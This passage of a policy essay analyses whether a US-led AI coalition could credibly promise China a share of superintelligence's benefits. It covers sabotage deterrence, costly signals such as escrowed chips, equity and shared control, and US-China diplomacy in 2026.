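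Deterrence under MAIM is supposed to be mutual, so the coalition could threaten a Chinese project too. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that the US must make clear its position on rivals' destabilizing AI projects. The coalition could combine such a threat with an offer of benefits if China stops. MacAskill's plan includes the offer, but it penalizes refusal with exclusion from AI-related trade and doesn't mention sabotage.

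In this situation, a stronger sabotage threat from the coalition reduces the share it must offer China. Suppose China is behind and has a 20% chance of winning the same prize of 100, so continuing is worth 20 to it. If the coalition could sabotage the Chinese project with a 50% chance of success, continuing would be worth only 10, and China should stop in return for any share above 10. China's ability to sabotage the coalition has the opposite effect, so with both threats in place, China's share would depend on which side could do more damage to the other.

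China might still refuse to stop, whatever benefits the coalition was willing to offer. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the US to be ready to use a threat, but with the aim of encouraging a mutual deal. An offer that required only China to stop would leave it in permanent second place, which they expect it to reject.

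Generous benefits could also erode the coalition's lead. Chips are the riskiest thing to share, because China lacks computing power most, and hardware that runs a finished model can often help train the next one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as open questions whether engineers could make secure chips that only run finished models or only accept particular workloads. If they could, a coalition might share computing power without giving China the means to compete.

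Access to a model over the internet is safer. The operator can refuse requests that would help with AI research and look for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. But a model that is good at programming would probably still speed up Chinese research somewhat. Cash would help China catch up only if China could spend it on chips or expertise. Finished products such as medicines would hardly affect the lead.

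The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a comparable bargain, in which nuclear-armed states share civilian nuclear technology with states that promise not to seek weapons. Because civilian facilities can also help a weapons program, the bargain depends on inspections. Sharing chips with China would require similar inspections, and the coalition would have to decide how much of its lead it was willing to risk losing if they failed.

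### Restraint as the reward

A state that stops may be able to get its rival to stop too, which would be more valuable than a share of the proceeds. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. If so, the objection from Rehman and colleagues is much weaker, because a state that halted would lose its program but would no longer have to fear its rival's.

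But each government might do even better by racing while the other held back. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 40 to each country, from the AI it can safely use, and racing alone is worth 100 if the country keeps control of its AI and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is 40%, racing is worth 60 on average and both governments are tempted to cheat. Neither is tempted if the chance is 70%, because racing is then worth only 30. So Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds without outside help only if governments take the dangers of superintelligence very seriously.

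A threat of sabotage makes the conclusion easier to reach. With a 40% chance of losing control and a separate 40% chance that sabotage succeeds, racing alone is worth 36, slightly less than restraint. Neither country then needs a promise of benefits to hold back. This is the most persuasive argument that threats make benefit promises less necessary, because the threat only has to make cheating unattractive, not outweigh the entire prize.

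Others doubt that restraint would be in a country's interest. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that because AI could amplify a state's power, a government that cared greatly about power and worried little about losing control would want to race even if its rival had stopped. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that restraint is rational only when each country is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained as well. Her proposed pact would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that neither country had to trust the other. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judged in September that the two countries were not ready to slow down but still had plenty to discuss.

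A coalition of the kind MacAskill proposes would ask China to stop while its own members went on to build superintelligence. Because the coalition would not restrain itself in return, it would have to offer China benefits or some share of control instead.

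## Would China have reason to believe a promise to share?

Hendrycks and Khoja think no state can trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it. If they are right, a promise to share the proceeds is worth little, because a government that set out to dominate China would be unlikely to keep it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, object that this view ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. They ask how the US could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a strategic monopoly. They argue that this approach should be weighed against other ways to avoid a war, but don't claim it is the best one.

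Patell and Guest study pledges not to destroy a rival, so applying their analysis to pledges of money or technology is an inference. A promise to share is easier to trust in one respect, because China would notice a missed payment at once but might learn of an attack too late. It is harder to trust in another, because successive US governments would have to keep handing wealth to a rival, whereas a pledge of restraint only requires the US not to act.

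### Why a promise made today might not hold

A state's commitment is credible if others have reason to believe the state will keep it. Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. The first is the power shift problem, which is that a pledge made today may not bind a state that later becomes far stronger. The US now depends on trade, allies and its reputation, so its present conduct is weak evidence of how it would behave without those constraints. Penalties also become a weaker deterrent. A fine of $100 billion would hurt today, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied.

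The same growth would make some promises to share benefits cheaper to keep, while the temptation to dominate probably grows with power. If the American economy grew tenfold, a fixed annual payment to China would take up a tenth as large a share of it. But the payment would also matter less to China as the gap widened, and a promised percentage of the profits would not become easier to pay.

The type shift problem is that intentions and leaders change. In models of signaling, a state's "type" is a hidden characteristic, which in this case is how much the state would want to exploit its dominance. Type is usually fixed in these models, but in reality elections replace governments and individual leaders change their aims. Patell and Guest add that adversaries may expect American leaders to become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance. So even if China believed the president who signed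 an agreement, it could still doubt later presidents.

These doubts raise the price of a deal. In the bargaining example, if sabotage has a 60% chance of success, China needs a share worth at least 40 on average, out of a prize of 100. The less likely the US is to pay, the more it has to promise:

| Chance that the US keeps its promise | Smallest promise China should accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40 |
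| 80% | 50 |
| 67% | 60 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 40% | 100 |
| Below 40% | None |

If China puts the chance of payment below 40%, even a promise of the entire prize is worth less to it than an attack. Talks could fail even if China thinks payment is much likelier than that. An American government that fully intended to pay would count the whole promised share as a loss, and in the example it would give up at most 60. That would not be enough for China if it put the chance of payment below about 67%.

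### Costly signals

A government can try to prove its good intentions by accepting a cost that a dishonest government would avoid. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of cost, using a model adapted from James Fearon's work. In the model, the US is either restrained or aggressive, and only the US knows which. The US sends a signal, and China then decides whether to start a preventive war. If China does not, the US gains dominance and chooses whether to exploit it.

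Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive US would gain 50 from exploiting dominance, a restrained US would gain nothing from it, and the US would lose 30 in a preventive war.

A sunk cost is one that the US pays immediately, whatever it does later. An aggressive US that pays 10 ends up with 40 if it exploits its dominance and −10 if it doesn't, so the payment has no effect on its choice. The payment also doesn't reveal whether the US is restrained or aggressive. A restrained US would pay up to 30 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 80, because it would also gain the chance to dominate. Installment costs fall due later, again regardless of what the US does, and they fail for the same reason. A generous early payment to China would be a sunk cost, so it would make China richer without proving that more was coming.

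Tying hands means arranging a penalty that the US suffers only if it breaks its word. A penalty above 50 would restrain even an aggressive US, so China would not need to know which type it faced. The usual method is a public promise, which exposes leaders to anger at home and abroad if they break it. Patell and Guest think this penalty would probably be too small to work alone. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the US gained by it, and other countries can punish a state only while it still needs them. Patell and Guest still think the penalty would be more than zero, since a country might prefer prosperity and respect to ruling as a tyrant.

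To make a promise to share credible, the penalty for breaking it only has to exceed what the US would gain by withholding China's share. A small share is therefore easier to guarantee than a large one, but China would demand a large one if its sabotage threat were strong.

The remaining kind is a reducible cost, which the US incurs up front and recovers by keeping its promise. Patell and Guest consider this among the more promising signals because it doesn't depend on voters or foreign opinion.

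### Escrow

Their main example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the US keeps its commitment. The US could place many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run its models. If the US broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

One difficulty is deciding when the host should return the assets. If the US got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Chips partly avoid this problem because the US could leave them abroad indefinitely and still use them. Alternatively, the host could return the assets long after the US reached some agreed level of AI, which would give its rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

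The amount is also hard to set. Congress would resist a very large deposit, a small one would not deter an aggressive government, and economic growth could weaken the deterrent effect of either. Patell and Guest suggest deposits that increase with the American economy, or things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. A sufficiently powerful US might also take the assets back by force. The host country could reduce that risk by destroying the assets as soon as it saw an attack on China, so the US would have to strike both countries at once to recover them.

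Escrow might suit a promise to share somewhat better than a promise of restraint. If the US missed a payment, then instead of destroying the chips, the host could let China use them, which would compensate China as well as punish the US. The two governments would first have to agree on a host they both trusted, and the US would have to accept that China might one day use its chips for AI.

Patell and Guest also consider ways to prevent betrayal rather than only discourage it. Developers could train American AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, which would partly back up the sovereignty pledge in MacAskill's plan. But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. China would also have to check that the US had no secret system without the restriction, that nobody had removed the restriction from the known systems, and that those systems would not help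 build an unrestricted successor. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might produce ordinary research with military uses.

### A rival that is unsure

Patell and Guest reach a more hopeful conclusion when they drop the assumption that China is certain of the worst. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can deliver a strategic monopoly, that the US is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy China. They may also expect American dominance to be temporary. In that case, the US would only need to keep China's fears below the level at which China would risk a war, rather than remove them entirely.

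Suppose, as in the bargaining example, that American domination would do China 100 units of harm, and that an attack certain to prevent it would do China 20. China should then attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. If it is sure that the US will gain the power to dominate, it must be at least 80% confident that the US won't use that power to have no reason to attack. If it sees only a 40% chance that the US will gain the power, 50% confidence is enough.

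Uncertainty about how much power superintelligence would give the US also makes a promise to share more credible. If the US still needs trading partners, other countries can punish it for breaking its word. Chinese experts reportedly doubt that superintelligence would bring a sudden, decisive advantage, which makes China easier to reassure. But a successful intelligence recursion could remove those doubts in a few months, and the US would then need stronger commitments than it had prepared.

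### What China could hold on to

China need not rely entirely on American intentions if it receives something that the US or a coalition would find hard to take back. A promise of later payments offers the least protection, because China would have received nothing while AGI's builders grew stronger, and a future government could refuse to pay.

Equity gives China a legal claim from the start. In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an "open global investment" model, in which companies develop AGI with shareholders from many countries and governments act to reduce the risk of expropriation. Chinese investors could buy shares before anyone knew how valuable AGI would be. They could also sell them if they began to distrust the arrangement, although the price would fall if other investors shared their fears. The American government would have some reason not to seize Chinese shares, because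 doing so would alarm every other foreign shareholder. But states do seize or freeze assets in serious conflicts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The equity that MacAskill would reserve for non-members is even easier to revoke, because China would lose it if it lost its good standing.

Benefits that China can use immediately require less trust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would stop dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. China would not have to wait for a share of the benefits from an American superintelligence. If the agreement collapsed, China might lose services that run on American computers, but it would keep its own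 models and any others it had downloaded. It would give up the chance of a much larger gain in return for benefits that the US could not easily withdraw.

Shared control could last longest, depending on its form. A vote on a board is only as secure as the board's rules. The kill switches and divided model weights in MacAskill's plan would be harder to override, but they protect only the founding members, which don't include China. Extending them to China would mean the AI could run only with China's consent, which the US might not accept. Even then, the guarantee would not be permanent, because the US could secretly train a replacement that didn't need China's consent.

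In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a government can later withhold wealth it has shared, while shared power lasts longer. They are discussing citizens whose work AI has automated, but the reasoning applies fairly well to China. A state that receives only money depends on the giver's willingness to keep paying, but one that also shares control can refuse to cooperate if the payments stop.

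### Could the threat of sabotage enforce a promise?

China can already threaten sabotage without anyone granting it that power. Hendrycks and Khoja want this threat to back agreements about what states may build. They do not discuss payments, but China could use the same threat to collect what a coalition owed it. If the coalition missed a payment, China might tamper with the next training run.

China's threat of sabotage works only while the coalition's project remains vulnerable. Most of the benefits would come after superintelligence existed, and by then the coalition might be able to protect its datacenters, find the saboteurs and disable their tools. China would then lose its means of enforcing the agreement at about the time it was due to receive most of its share. The coalition might also harden its datacenters earlier for ordinary security reasons, and China could not easily distinguish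 this from preparation to break the agreement.

The two sides could reduce the problem by proceeding in stages. The coalition would hand over part of China's share before each major training run, and China would agree not to sabotage that run. This would also limit the coalition's losses if China took the benefits and attacked anyway. But once sabotage was no longer possible, the coalition would no longer need China's consent, so China would have to receive its full share before then or secure some lasting control over the AI. If neither side knew exactly when sabotage would stop working, the coalition would have reason to keep sharing for somewhat longer.

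Nuclear weapons might give China leverage for much longer. If Fearon is right that AGI would not free the US from the danger of nuclear retaliation, China could still deter an attempt to destroy it, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a US failure to share profits. A lasting nuclear deterrent would therefore do more to make a US pledge to respect China's survival credible than a pledge to share profits.

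### What Washington and Beijing had said by December 2026

The two governments came closest to discussing shared benefits in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Americans named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump prefers that term for AI in general. The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also mentions benefits but uses the term AI. Neither statement includes an offer to give the other country a share.

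Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A jointly governed AGI project would be hard to reconcile with that position.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not use that phrase. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention sharing AI's gains. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation,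 according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific result was an agreement between the two leaders, announced by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work in practice. The agreement is closer to a pledge of restraint than to a promise of benefits, and the pledge is weak because a human leader could still decide to use AI to dominate a rival.

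Patell and Guest would class diplomatic assurances of this kind largely as "cheap talk", which proves little because an insincere government could offer it just as easily. They do see some value in regular meetings. New leaders can use them to renew old assurances, which helps with the type shift problem, and the two governments can negotiate commitments that demand more of them.

An escrow that could give China the use of American chips would require nearly the opposite of recent American policy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas datacenters where Chinese customers can rent computing power. AsiaOne reported that Bessent also argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

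Some American analysts would leave such benefits out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favor a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and access to American models. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends narrow talks and maximum pressure through export controls. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main unfinished business AsiaOne mentioned was tariffs.
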